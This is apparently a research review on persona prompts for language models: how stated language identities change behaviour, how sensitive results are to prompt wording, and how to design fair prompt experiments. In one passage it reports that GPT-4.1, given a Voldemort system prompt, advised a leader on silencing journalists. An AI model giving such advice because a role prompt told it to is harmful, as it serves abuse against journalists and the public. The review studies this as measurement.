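| 0.1% to 1% | Korean, Persian, Bulgarian | 0.777 | 68.4 |
| Under 0.1% | Swahili, Tamil, Javanese | 0.577 | 37.9 |

In languages with less text, the model took on roles less often, and its role-playing and default activations were closer together. GPT-4.1-mini decided which replies were fully in the role, and it may be a worse judge of Tamil than of Spanish. Nobody checked the translations. But when Yoo and colleagues recomputed the axes from all the replies, including those the judge had rejected, the relation between similarity and a language's share of the web was the same. It also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama-3.3-70B.

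Chinese is an exception. Its similarity to English was only 0.621, despite the large amount of Chinese text online, and its default and role-playing states were further apart than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant has a component that the English one lacks, possibly related to following rules, since Qwen's developer is Chinese.

These results make it harder to assume that a role instruction has the same effect once it is translated. A model told in Swahili that it is a doctor may take on the role much less strongly than one told in Spanish. In Dutch and Chinese, the model probably plays its roles fairly often, but the Chinese result suggests that it may take them on differently in that language. The study can't show whether the language of the system prompt alone is responsible, because the questions and replies changed language too.

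### Speaking as someone and answering as someone

The judge in these experiments counted a model as fully role-playing if it spoke as the character without presenting itself as an AI. A model could do that and still make judgments much as before. *Personascope* (2026), by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, measured the two separately by asking models questions, without examining their activations. It gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B personas including Voldemort and Marie Curie. One score, from 0 to 1, reflected how firmly the model claimed to be the persona. Another reflected how far its answers to value questions moved towards harm.

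Most combinations of model, persona and method scored high on identity and low on change in values, and none showed the reverse. When Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 examples of Voldemort's answers, it introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to advise a leader on silencing journalists. When they used a two-sentence system prompt instead, it also introduced itself as Voldemort, but gave the advice. A system prompt can therefore change more than a model's voice, but a model that convincingly claims to be a character may not have changed its values.

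The effect also depends on the model. Under the Voldemort system prompt, Llama scored 0.96 for identity and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35, mostly because Claude kept answering as an assistant, not because it refused.

Most of these scores come from only eight samples per question, and some changed considerably with the wording of the question. The values score also measures only movement towards harm. The Marie Curie persona scored almost zero on it, although the model held that identity firmly. A Dutch-speaker persona presumably would too, even if it completely changed the model's views on family or religion.

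In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used behavioural tests and probes for what a model represents as true to study models playing characters such as Aristotle, who thought that the Sun went round the Earth. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on what they represented as true. Some kinds of further training had more effect. If language works the same way, a model told that it knows no Chinese may say so while still representing *niao* as a bird. The results from Yuan and colleagues' valence probes are consistent with this, as is the fact that Zhang's game characters repeated speech they supposedly couldn't understand.

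### The search for a monolingual state

The nearest thing to an internal representation of language identity is a direction in a model's activations that controls which language it writes. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found such directions in seven models. In one test on Qwen 3.5-2B, pushing the activations towards Chinese made 99.4% of the output charactersChinese, compared with 2.7% for a push of the same size in a random direction. The most effective layers varied with the model, the language pair and which of the two languages the model was switched to.

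This direction affects the language of the text, not the background of the speaker. When Srivastav applied a moderate push on 200 easy science questions, the model reasoned in Chinese on 98% of them. It got 80.5% right, compared with 92% normally, but much of the drop came from badly formatted replies. Of the 174 replies with a valid answer, 92.5% were correct, so the model kept nearly all of the knowledge it needed when it switched languages.

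*Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and another language, and found that the two represent English differently, especially in areas such as food and social identity. Those differences come from training, and there is no evidence that telling a bilingual model it is monolingual reproduces them.

No published study seems to have isolated a representation of being monolingual. Yuan and colleagues came closest to looking for one, but their probes predicted the shape or valence of a word, not how many languages the persona spoke. Even a probe that predicted this might only be detecting the word "bilingual" in the prompt.

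Patching would be more convincing. A researcher could give a model two Dutch system prompts that differ by one word, one saying it speaks "only" Dutch and the other "also" Dutch, and ask about the same Chinese words after each. If copying activations from the "only" run into the "also" run made the model stop using the meaning of those words, those activations would carry some of the effect of being monolingual. To count as a general representation, they would also have to work for other languages and wordings.

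## How far do results depend on the wording of the instruction?

An experimenter could replace "you are a native speaker of Dutch" with "Dutch is your native language", or put the same sentence on its own line. Neither change alters the persona, so neither should alter the model's answers. When such changes do alter the answers, the model shows prompt sensitivity. If this sensitivity is strong, a result obtained with one sentence may depend mostly on its wording and be little evidence of how playing a Dutch speaker affects the model.

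Few experiments have tested different wordings of an instruction that assigns a language identity. In the main experiment that did, rewording changed the size of the persona's average effects but mostly not their direction. Changes to other parts of the prompt can matter more, and have made some models abandon a role they had kept to.

### From punctuation to paraphrase

The best-known early evidence comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the words of each prompt and changed only its formatting, such as whether a label read "Passage" or "PASSAGE" and whether a colon or a line break followed it. In an extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on one task differed by 76 points between equivalent formats. Across tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points.

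Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in a different format.

These models are now old, and the scoring may have exaggerated the problem. Sclar and colleagues mostly took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this method, like strict word matching, can mark a model wrong even when it would write the right answer. They tested seven models on six sets of questions in 12 wordings. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings when scored by option probabilities. When another model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings fell from 28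 percentage points to half a point.

Human annotators largely agreed with that judge, so the scoring did cause much of the apparent sensitivity. But individual answers can change even when the average is stable. By the annotators' scoring, at least one of the 12 wordings changed whether the answer was right on 27% of the questions they checked. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 48%.

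Models from 2025 are still sensitive to changes in the prompt, though some changes affect them much more than others. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy for each kind of change, in percentage points, averaged over the six sets. "Padding" means stray characters before and after the prompt, and "added context" includes personas and emotional phrases.

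| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to performance, except for GPT-5. This is mildly reassuring about Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which used Llama-3.3-70B and only one wording per condition. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. The questions also had correct answers that the model could know. A model has much less information to base its answer on when given a made-up word like *bodubo*, so wording may affect that answer more.

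Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from the changes to the prompt. This share would be zero if a model got the same questions right in every version, and 100% if it got every question right in some versions and every question wrong in the others. It was about half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers would have changed on a second try.

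In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that a single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every question, so researchers can't remove the effect of wording by finding one good version. In the four models tested, the particular pairing of wording and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual questions.

Rewording does not always change the results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models questions such as whether they would first deal with a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour, if both were out in the rain. Rewording 262 questions of this kind caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the dog or its equivalent first.

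### Three versions of the native-speaker sentence

Won and Hu tested three wordings of a language identity. The original was "You are a native Korean speaker", or the same sentence with one of 11 other languages. One variant added "who grew up using that language" and the other added "who currently uses that language". They ran all three on 100 of their 600 advice questions with Claude Opus 4.6 and a small open-weight model, Gemma-4-E4B.

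The models' answers under each of the three wordings were compared with the advice they gave when working in the language itself. For 14 of 17 measures of style, the difference was in the same direction under all three wordings. The other three changed direction, but their differences were never significant. All eight measures of practical guidance were lower under every wording, six of them significantly so each time.

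The sizes of the differences varied more with the wording of the instruction. The persona's advice was less emotionally expressive and less attentive to relationships than the native-language advice, but these differences shrank when the instruction said that the speaker "currently uses" the language. The differences in prosocial wording and in words about conflict were significant under only some versions of the instruction. In the forced choice between actions, every version produced more confrontational choices than working in the language did, but the size of this difference varied.

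All three wordings differed from the native-language answers in the same direction on 14 of the 17 measures. This is a good result, but chance alone would produce such agreement on about eight or nine measures, because all three wordings are compared with the same native-language answers. If a measure had no real differences, the three wordings' scores and the native-language score would vary only by chance, and the native-language score would be the highest or lowest of the four half the time. In either case, all three wordings would differ from it in the same direction.

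The choice of models also made the result on confrontation more likely to hold across wordings. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap of the eight models in the full experiment (11.1 points), while Gemma-4-E4B had a gap of 0.7 points in the opposite direction, so the average over the two comes almost entirely from Claude. A slight change in wording was unlikely to reverse a gap that large, but it might well have reversed the gap in models where it was small.

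Won and Hu tested whether the gap between the persona and the native-language answers remains when the instruction is reworded. They did not report the same test for the gap between the persona and no persona, which matters more for anyone who wants to know what the persona does. In the full experiment, the persona lowered confrontation by only 1.8 points compared with plain English, and it is not known whether that drop would have remained with the wording "who grew up using that language".

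The variants also changed the instruction only slightly. Both kept the words "native speaker" and added something true of most native speakers. Neither is an exact paraphrase, since a Korean who emigrated as a child grew up with Korean but may hardly use it now. Some of the change under "currently uses" could therefore be reasonable, because that wording describes a slightly different person.

### The rest of the prompt

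A persona instruction is usually only part of a prompt. In Zhang's role-playing game, it came with a character sheet, a structured record of the scene and a companion's question. Several models used hidden information heavily in one version of the game but hardly at all in a sparser one, although both stated the same limit on what the character could perceive. To find out why, Zhang replaced parts of the sparse prompt with features of the fuller one.

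These swaps used English speech out of the character's earshot, so they don't directly test a persona that lacks a language. The table gives net use in percentage points, which is how much replies revealed the hidden fact after subtracting lucky guesses. A dash marks a combination that Zhang did not run.

| Model | Sparse prompt | Scene layout swapped | Character sheet swapped | Question swapped | All features swapped |
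|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 62 | 1 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 19 | 68 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 87 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 60 | 71 | 85 | 100 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | – | – | – | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 21 |

When only the layout of the scene changed, Gemma-4-31B went from always keeping the secret to revealing it in most replies. Qwen3.8-27B barely reacted to the layout but revealed the secret when the character sheet changed. The same swaps had similar effects on 96 new scenes, raising Gemma's score from 0 to 96 points and Qwen's from 6 to 72, so the effects were not limited to particular scenes. Neither swap alone affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the full set of changes raised its score to 21. An experimenter who tested one change at a time could have concluded that Gemini was unaffected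 by these changes.

The scores of four proprietary models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, hardly changed, staying at or below 1 point even with every feature swapped. The seven remaining open-weight models, including Phi-4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, had little room to get worse because they already scored between 72 and 98 with the sparse prompt. With all the features swapped, they scored at least 98.

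Zhang also ran a smaller test, on four models, with speech in a language the character didn't understand. Starting from the fuller prompt, Zhang changed the companion's question to a direct request for the item and its location. Net use rose from 70 to 95 points in Seed-OSS-36B and fell from 89 to 66 in Phi-4. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B changed by less than 5 points. The average over the four models moved by about half a point, so reporting only the average would hide the large changes in two of them.

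An instruction meant to strengthen the role can affect models just as unevenly. When the system prompt included an instruction to preserve the limits of the character's knowledge, net use of foreign speech fell by about half in Gemma-4-31B (from 46 to 23 points) and Qwen3.8-27B (from 50 to 23), but stayed at about 84 in Qwen3.5-9B.

### "You are", "think of" and an interview

Researchers also introduce personas in different forms. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 papers for *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* and found three common ways to assign a role. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone else ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or present an interview in which the speaker has already stated their gender and ethnicity. It can convey the identity with a plain description, with labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), or with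 just a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". Combining these gave nine forms, which they tested on five open-weight models.

Their Hispanic personas come close to a language identity. They asked every persona to describe itself, using prompts that were entirely in English and never mentioned a language. Some models answered in another language when the persona was Hispanic. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of Hispanic personas' self-descriptions that were not in English.

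| Form of the persona | OLMo-2-32B | Gemma-3-27B | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are", plain description | 72.2 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 8.3 |
| "Think of", plain description | 98.8 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Interview, plain description | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| "You are", labelled categories | 6.2 | 22.8 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Depending on the form of the instruction, OLMo-2-32B wrote either almost everything or nothing in a language other than English. Which form caused more switching also varied by model. "Think of" produced more non-English text than "you are" in the two larger models and less in the two smaller ones. The interview form stopped the switching in three models and slightly increased it in the fourth. A researcher who used only one form could therefore find that a Hispanic persona makes a model switch languages, or that it doesn't, depending on the form they chose.

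Other results depended less on wording. Lutz and colleagues wrote two phrasings of every form and found that the choice between them had no significant effect on how unequally the models stereotyped different groups. The choice of form mattered more. The interview form and the use of names reduced that inequality in every model, significantly so in nearly every comparison with the alternatives.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) also reports that wording matters less than persona design when models simulate participants in psychological studies. It compared three wordings of a demographic persona, which began "You are participating", "Imagine you are a person" and "You have been recruited". The simulation's score differed by up to 13.3 points between wordings, but in every combination of model and study it differed more between persona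 designs (by 3.2 to 24.4 points). In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the wording of the sentence telling a model to answer as its persona had only a modest effect on how well the model's answers matched survey data from different countries.

A difference of 13.3 points is still large for a change in wording alone. When Yuan and colleagues changed Llama's persona from a Dutch monolingual to a bilingual, its score on the shape task fell by 13.73 points. The two scores measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even Llama's largest drop may be no bigger than rewording could produce.

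### When the instruction is translated

Translating a persona instruction also rewords it, often in ways the experimenter can't avoid. Yuan and colleagues' monolingual prompt includes the clause "and do not speak any other language", which in English can be read as a statement about the speaker or as an order to the model. A Dutch translator has to choose between *spreekt geen andere taal*, which is a statement, and *spreek geen andere taal*, which is an order. A model that obeys the order only has to reply in Dutch, whereas the statement describes someone who wouldn't understand Chinese. Mandarin also distinguishes *bu hui shuo*, being unable to speak a language, from *bu shuo*, not speaking it.

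There is some evidence that models treat orders and statements differently once they are translated. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) had a model translate the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into Mandarin, French and Spanish. Mason then gave four models the prompt in each language, followed by user messages in English that tested whether they obeyed particular instructions.

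Average obedience varied only moderately across languages, and not in the same direction for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 in English and 0.74 in Spanish, while Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 0.73 and 0.79. Obedience to individual instructions varied far more. One instruction restricted which tools the model could use when saving changes to code. Haiku obeyed it every time in English and never in Mandarin, while Gemini Flash 2.0 did the reverse.

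Mason then rewrote this instruction as a list of facts, such as "Disabled" followed by the names of the tools. The variance between languages fell by 81%, and Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0 to 1, but Gemini's problem with the instruction remained. In another test, removing any single instruction from Haiku's English prompt made Haiku follow the rest less well overall, while most removals from the Spanish prompt helped. After Mason reworded three of the Spanish commands as statements, the instructions interfered with each other less, including some that Mason had not reworded.

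Mason's explanation is that commands carry different social force in different languages, and that models have learned those conventions. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the rewritten instruction also replaced a conditional procedure with a simple list, which might be easier to follow in any language. No native speaker checked the translations, and some of them changed more than the grammar. The Mandarin version put one word in bold that was plain in English, and the Spanish version turned "Explore", the name of a tool, into an ordinary verb. Each check had only three trials, and all the results come from one long prompt about programming.

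The narrower conclusion, that a faithful translation of an instruction can have a very different effect on the same model, is better supported and is the one that matters for language identities. The difference can also be in opposite directions in two models. "You are a native speaker of Dutch" is a statement rather than a command, so on Mason's account translation should change its effect less than that of "Answer as a native speaker of Dutch". No published experiment seems to have compared the two. Translators also have to make choices that English leaves open, such as whether to address the model with the familiar Dutch *je* or the polite *u*.

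Yuan and colleagues' monolingual and bilingual prompts were in different languages, so their instructions may have differed in unintended ways. The same could be true when researchers compare a Dutch persona described in Dutch with a Chinese persona described in Chinese.

### A stable direction and a stable size

Suppose an experimenter tries three wordings of a Dutch persona, and they lower a model's ratings of nasal-initial words by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 points compared with a Chinese persona. The direction of the effect is the same for all three wordings, but its size varies. With a second model, the wordings lower the ratings by 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 points, so both the direction and the size are stable. With a third model, the ratings change by −0.6, +0.1 and +0.5 points, so both the direction and the size depend on the wording.

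An effect that keeps the same direction across wordings is enough to support a claim such as "this model rates nasal-initial words lower as a Dutch speaker than as a Chinese speaker". Louwerse and Qu's finding predicts a direction, so checking for that direction would be a fair test of it. Won and Hu's check supports the same kind of claim, that the persona's advice contains less practical guidance than advice written in the language.

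Many interesting claims, however, are about the size of an effect. Examples are that a persona reacts half as strongly as real Dutch people do, that Qwen is more sensitive to a stated identity than Llama, or that a persona closes 9% of the gap to survey answers. A researcher can make such claims only if the effect stays about the same size across wordings. With effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, a model could look too weak, about right or exaggerated next to human data, depending on the wording. Nearly all the percentages published for language and country personas come from one or two wordings, so they are only rough guides to personas in general.

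Collecting more answers with the same wording makes the estimate of an effect more precise, but the effect could still be half as large with another wording. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) makes this point about simulated survey respondents, whose answers vary systematically between prompts that mean the same thing. An ordinary significance test checks whether a difference would recur with new answers to the same prompts. Checking whether it would also recur with new prompts requires a sample of wordings.

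If even the direction of the effect changes with the wording, the experimenter can conclude only that a particular prompt changed a particular model's answers. That may be enough for a game studio, which will use one fixed prompt and can test it on the model it plans to ship. Gemma-4-31B's results show that the studio would have to test again after changing the layout of its scenes. A psycholinguist needs more, because a claim about how a model plays Dutch speakers has to hold for more than one description of a Dutch speaker.

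## How can a prompt be made a fair experimental treatment?

A treatment is whatever an experimenter deliberately varies to see its effect. Suppose a model calls 60% of words positive when told that it speaks only Dutch, and 50% when told that it speaks Dutch and English. An experimenter can attribute the difference to the second language only if the two prompts differ in no other way and the changed words affect only which languages the imagined speaker knows. Other wordings of the same two descriptions must also give about the same result. Prompts can fail each of these conditions, and each failure needs a different remedy.

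### What readers add to a description

Survey researchers have found that changing one fact in a description can change what people believe about many other facts. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly described it as a democracy or not a democracy, to test whether people are less willing to attack democracies. They also asked about ten background features of the country, such as its region, religion and wealth. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that people would not treat these features as results of the present government.

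In the simplest version, the two groups' beliefs differed on all ten features. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to imagine it as rich, Christian, white and allied with the United States. If they were less willing to attack it, any of these beliefs could have been the reason.

A fair comparison between two versions of a text requires what Dafoe and colleagues call information equivalence, which means that both versions leave readers with the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study. Assigning the versions at random makes the two groups of readers comparable, but differences in the text can still lead them to different beliefs about other things.

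The researchers tried three remedies. Asking people to consider the situation in general terms, without a particular country in mind, did little to reduce the differences in their beliefs about the country's background. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those subjects and closely related ones, but not on region or religion. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the form of government. In the story, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived or died, and if he died, the army took over. Beliefs about the country's background then differed much less.

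All the versions nevertheless led to the same conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy. A result is uncertain when information equivalence fails, but it may still be right.

Research on names gives another reason not to dismiss every such experiment. Experimenters often use a name to suggest a person's race, and *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021) examines the risk that the name suggests other characteristics too. But *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* reanalysed an experiment on politicians' replies to messages and found no evidence that the politicians responded to the other information in the names. An unintended hint distorts a result only if it affects the outcome. A persona's imagined age may matter little when a model decides whether *bodubo* sounds round, but a good deal when the model answers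 questions about divorce.

### Simulated people who change with the treatment

Language models fill in missing details too. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini act as a customer looking at one of 40 products. They set each product's price at 11 levels, from zero to twice the normal price. When the price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for a competing product and reported having paid more last time, even though raising a price in an experiment can't change what a real customer paid before.

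The simulated demand was also unrealistic. The 991 human participants bought less as prices rose, whereas the model's purchases first rose and then fell. Gui and Toubia explain that a model learns from a world in which prices are not set at random. It therefore infers from a high price what the shop and its other products are like, and its answers reflect those inferences as well as the price.

Adding detail to the prompt made the simulated purchase rates more accurate at first, then less accurate. With 14 demographic details, the rates were off by 0.225 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a measure of how readily the person spends money reduced the error to 0.097, but with 30 details it rose to 0.193. This may be because a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When the prompt stated a competitor's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no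 more than that, although real shoppers often don't check competitors' prices.

Gui and Toubia also told the model that the price had been drawn at random. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behaviour, which confounds this comparison too. Wedgwood and colleagues found that models often match survey answers better when they predict people's answers than when they play those people, so the change of role may explain part of the improvement.

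In a follow-up, *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect such unintended changes. They gave simulated survey respondents the same age and sex, then showed them one of two leading statements before a political question. In separate branches of the conversation, they asked about traits the statement should not affect, such as race and citizenship. The answers differed substantially between the two statements, so the model was in effect simulating different people.

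Researchers measured the difference between the two conditions with the total variation distance. This is half the sum, over all answers, of the absolute difference between the shares of personas giving that answer in each condition. If 30% of personas claim a university degree in one condition and 50% in the other, the distance is 0.2. Some distance will appear by chance, so researchers also need to compare two batches of answers to the same prompt.

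A longer persona description is not necessarily better controlled. Adding general details such as region, income and education initially increased the distance in several models, while adding details closely related to the political question usually reduced it.

### What "speaks only Dutch" also suggests

Most Dutch people speak some English, so a prompt about someone who speaks only Dutch describes an unusual person. A model may answer as an old villager with little schooling, or perhaps as a small child. If this persona gives more traditional answers about family life than a bilingual one, the reason may be its implied age rather than the number of languages it speaks.

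Researchers could check for this as Lin and colleagues did, by asking each persona its age, schooling and home region in separate conversations. Large differences between personas would be a clear warning, but similar answers would be only mildly reassuring, because a persona's stated traits can differ from the traits that influence its other answers.

Whether a difference in age is a problem depends on the research question. A researcher simulating actual Dutch monolinguals should want realistic ages, even if monolinguals are older than bilinguals on average. Someone trying to isolate the effect of knowing English needs the two personas to be alike in age and schooling.

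Stating these details in both prompts makes the personas more alike, but it can also make them hard to believe. A 25-year-old engineer in Amsterdam who knows no English is implausible without an explanation, and the model may supply one. Fixing one detail can also make the treatment a stronger hint about another. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if a scenario is set in the Middle East, the word "democracy" becomes a stronger hint about religion. Similarly, placing both personas in central Amsterdam could make not knowing English a stronger hint of old age.

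A story in which chance determines whether the persona learns a language may work better. The prompt could say that the persona's school had language-class places for exactly half its pupils and assigned them by lottery, and that the persona did or didn't get one. The prompt should state the odds, because a lottery in another of Dafoe and colleagues' experiments reduced unintended differences without removing them, possibly because readers guessed different odds. Chinese would be a more believable subject for the class than English, which Dutch children also pick up from television and games. It would also suit the valence task, since the lottery would determine whether the persona can understand *niao*.

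### Persona and language in every combination

Even if a model imagined nothing extra, the prompts might differ in more than the persona. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2025) notes that wording, length, language and the position of information can vary along with the treatment. One study in the review simulated Chinese people in Chinese and Americans in English. The cultural differences it found could come from the stated identity or from the language, and Lin says that a strong causal conclusion would require testing both identities in both languages.

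This is called a crossed design. The scores below are invented to show how it works for a Dutch persona. Each is the percentage of answers that match the reference labels.

| Language of the instruction | Monolingual persona | Bilingual persona | Effect of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 65 | 64 | −1 |
| English | 52 | 51 | −1 |
| Effect of the language | −13 | −13 | |

An experimenter who tests only the monolingual persona in Dutch and the bilingual persona in English will see a fall from 65 to 51. The persona accounts for 1 point of this 14-point fall, and the instruction language for the other 13. Yuan and colleagues tested only these two combinations.

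A different pattern could also produce the same fall of 14 points. Suppose the bilingual persona scored 55 with the instruction in Dutch, while the other three scores stayed the same. The persona would then lower the score by 10 points in Dutch and by 1 point in English. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the other. The experimenter should report both effects, because their average, −5.5, would describe neither language well.

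Also varying the language of the items gives a sharper test of the no-other-language clause. A Dutch monolingual and a Dutch-English bilingual both understand Dutch words and neither understands Chinese words, but only the bilingual understands English words. If a model plays both roles faithfully, switching personas should change its valence judgments of English words much more than its judgments of Dutch or Chinese words.

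### Why more test words don't help

A crossed design with one sentence per condition still can't separate the persona's effect from that of the particular sentence. This problem is familiar from experimental psychology, where researchers sometimes treat the few words or pictures they used as if no others were possible. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) calls this the fixed-effect fallacy and warns of a similar mistake, taking a single reply as representative of a prompt.

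Suppose that different wordings of the same persona produce scores with a standard deviation of 6 points. The experimenter draws *W* wordings for each of two conditions and subtracts one average score from the other. If the wordings are independent, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far it will typically be from the true value, is:

standard error = √(6²/*W* + 6²/*W*) = √(72/*W*)

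The standard error of the difference is √72, or about 8.5 points, with one wording per condition, and √3.6, or about 1.9 points, with 20. By the usual test, a difference has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, which is roughly 17 points with one wording and 4 points with 20. A fall of 14 points could therefore easily be an accident of wording if each condition has one wording, but this is very unlikely if each has 20.

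This formula does not include the number of test words. Using more words reduces a different error, which comes from testing only some of the possible words. For answers that are right about half the time, this error adds 5,000/*N* under the square root, where *N* is the number of answers in each condition. The table gives the combined standard error in points, assuming that the answers are otherwise independent.

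| Answers per condition | 1 wording | 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| 6,400 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 8.5 | 1.9 |

With one wording, collecting ten times as many answers reduces the error by only 0.4 points. Spreading the original 640 answers over 20 wordings, with 32 words for each, reduces it by 5.5 points.

Adding questions helps if each one comes with newly sampled wordings, because the number of wordings then grows with the number of questions. For evaluations of this kind, *Position* (2025) recommends at least three wordings per question, even if the budget covers fewer questions as a result.

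The experimenter can reduce the error further by writing the wordings in pairs. "Dutch is your mother tongue, and you know no other language" could be paired with "Dutch is your mother tongue, and you also know English". The effect of the shared first half on the answers then cancels out in the subtraction. If half of the variance between wordings is shared within pairs, the standard error with 20 pairs falls from 1.9 points to 1.3.

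The wordings must also describe the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, the answer format and the scoring the same. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that choosing which variants to allow requires a judgment about the subject matter and can't be done with statistics.

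### One equation for the whole experiment

A regression can estimate all these influences together. In its simplest form, the equation is:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × persona + *b*₂ × instruction language + *b*₃ × item language + wording + item + error

Here, persona is 0 for the monolingual and 1 for the bilingual. Instruction language and item language are each 0 for Dutch and 1 for English. In the invented table, if all the items were Dutch, *b*₀ would be 65, *b*₁ would be −1 and *b*₂ would be −13. The bilingual persona with an English instruction would score 65 − 1 − 13 = 51.

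The analysis treats wording and item as random terms. One wording may raise every score by 4 points and another may lower them all by 7, and some words are easier than others. The analysis estimates how much wordings and items vary and includes this variation in the uncertainty of *b*₁. To detect interactions, the experimenter adds two terms, persona × instruction language and persona × item language. The second tests the prediction about English words. When each answer is either right or wrong, a logistic regression uses the same terms to predict the odds of a right answer.

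Without the wording term, the analysis would treat 640 answers to one pair of sentences as 640 independent pieces of evidence about personas. Lin describes a similar error, in which researchers analyse 1,000 replies from one model as though they came from 1,000 participants.

### Controls and what they rule out

The crossed design compares a monolingual persona with a bilingual one, but it doesn't show how either persona changes the model's ordinary behaviour. Testing that requires more versions of the prompt. In this example, the text of each version follows the sentence "You are a helpful assistant".

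| Version | Added text |
|---|---|
| No persona | None |
| Irrelevant persona | Your favourite colour is green, and you like no other colour. |
| Native speaker | Your native language is Dutch. |
| Monolingual | Your native language is Dutch, and you speak no other language. |
| Bilingual | Your native language is Dutch, and you also speak fluent English. |

The no-persona control shows whether the "Dutch speaker's" answers differ from the model's usual answers to the same questions. It has to be run in both instruction languages, since a Dutch prompt may change the answers even without a persona.

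The irrelevant persona shows the effect of adding any similar sentence. In English, it has the same length (11 words) and grammar as the monolingual persona, including the denial at the end. If a persona who likes green lowers the score as much as one who speaks only Dutch, the effect has little to do with language. Comparing the monolingual persona with the plain native speaker shows the effect of the no-other-language clause, although those two prompts also differ in length.

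Experimenters need to check whether the treatment worked by testing the model's behaviour. Asking the persona whether it speaks English is not enough, because models often use knowledge that their characters deny having. A better test uses words that mean different things in different languages. In Dutch, *angel* means a sting, such as a bee's. A persona that knows only Dutch has no reason to find the word pleasant, so if the model rates it as much more pleasant than other Dutch words for painful things, English has probably influenced its answer.

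Replies that don't fit the answer format should have their own category. Suppose a model without a persona judges 75 of 100 words correctly and 25 incorrectly. With a monolingual persona, it judges 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and replies that it doesn't know the other 20. If the experimenter counts those 20 as wrong, accuracy appears to fall from 75% to 60%, but among the words the model judged, it is 75% both times. The persona actually made the model decline to judge a fifth of the words, which may be what the instruction intended. Synonyms and replies in the wrong language also need separate counts, because they have different causes.

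Repeated sampling rules out randomness in individual replies as the cause of a difference. Each repetition should start a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. A few repetitions may be enough. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), which had models rank statements about values, estimates were fairly stable with three runs. But for GPT-5.1, the average rankings under different paraphrases of the prompt correlated at only 0.10 to 0.30, so repeating one wording can't replace testing several.

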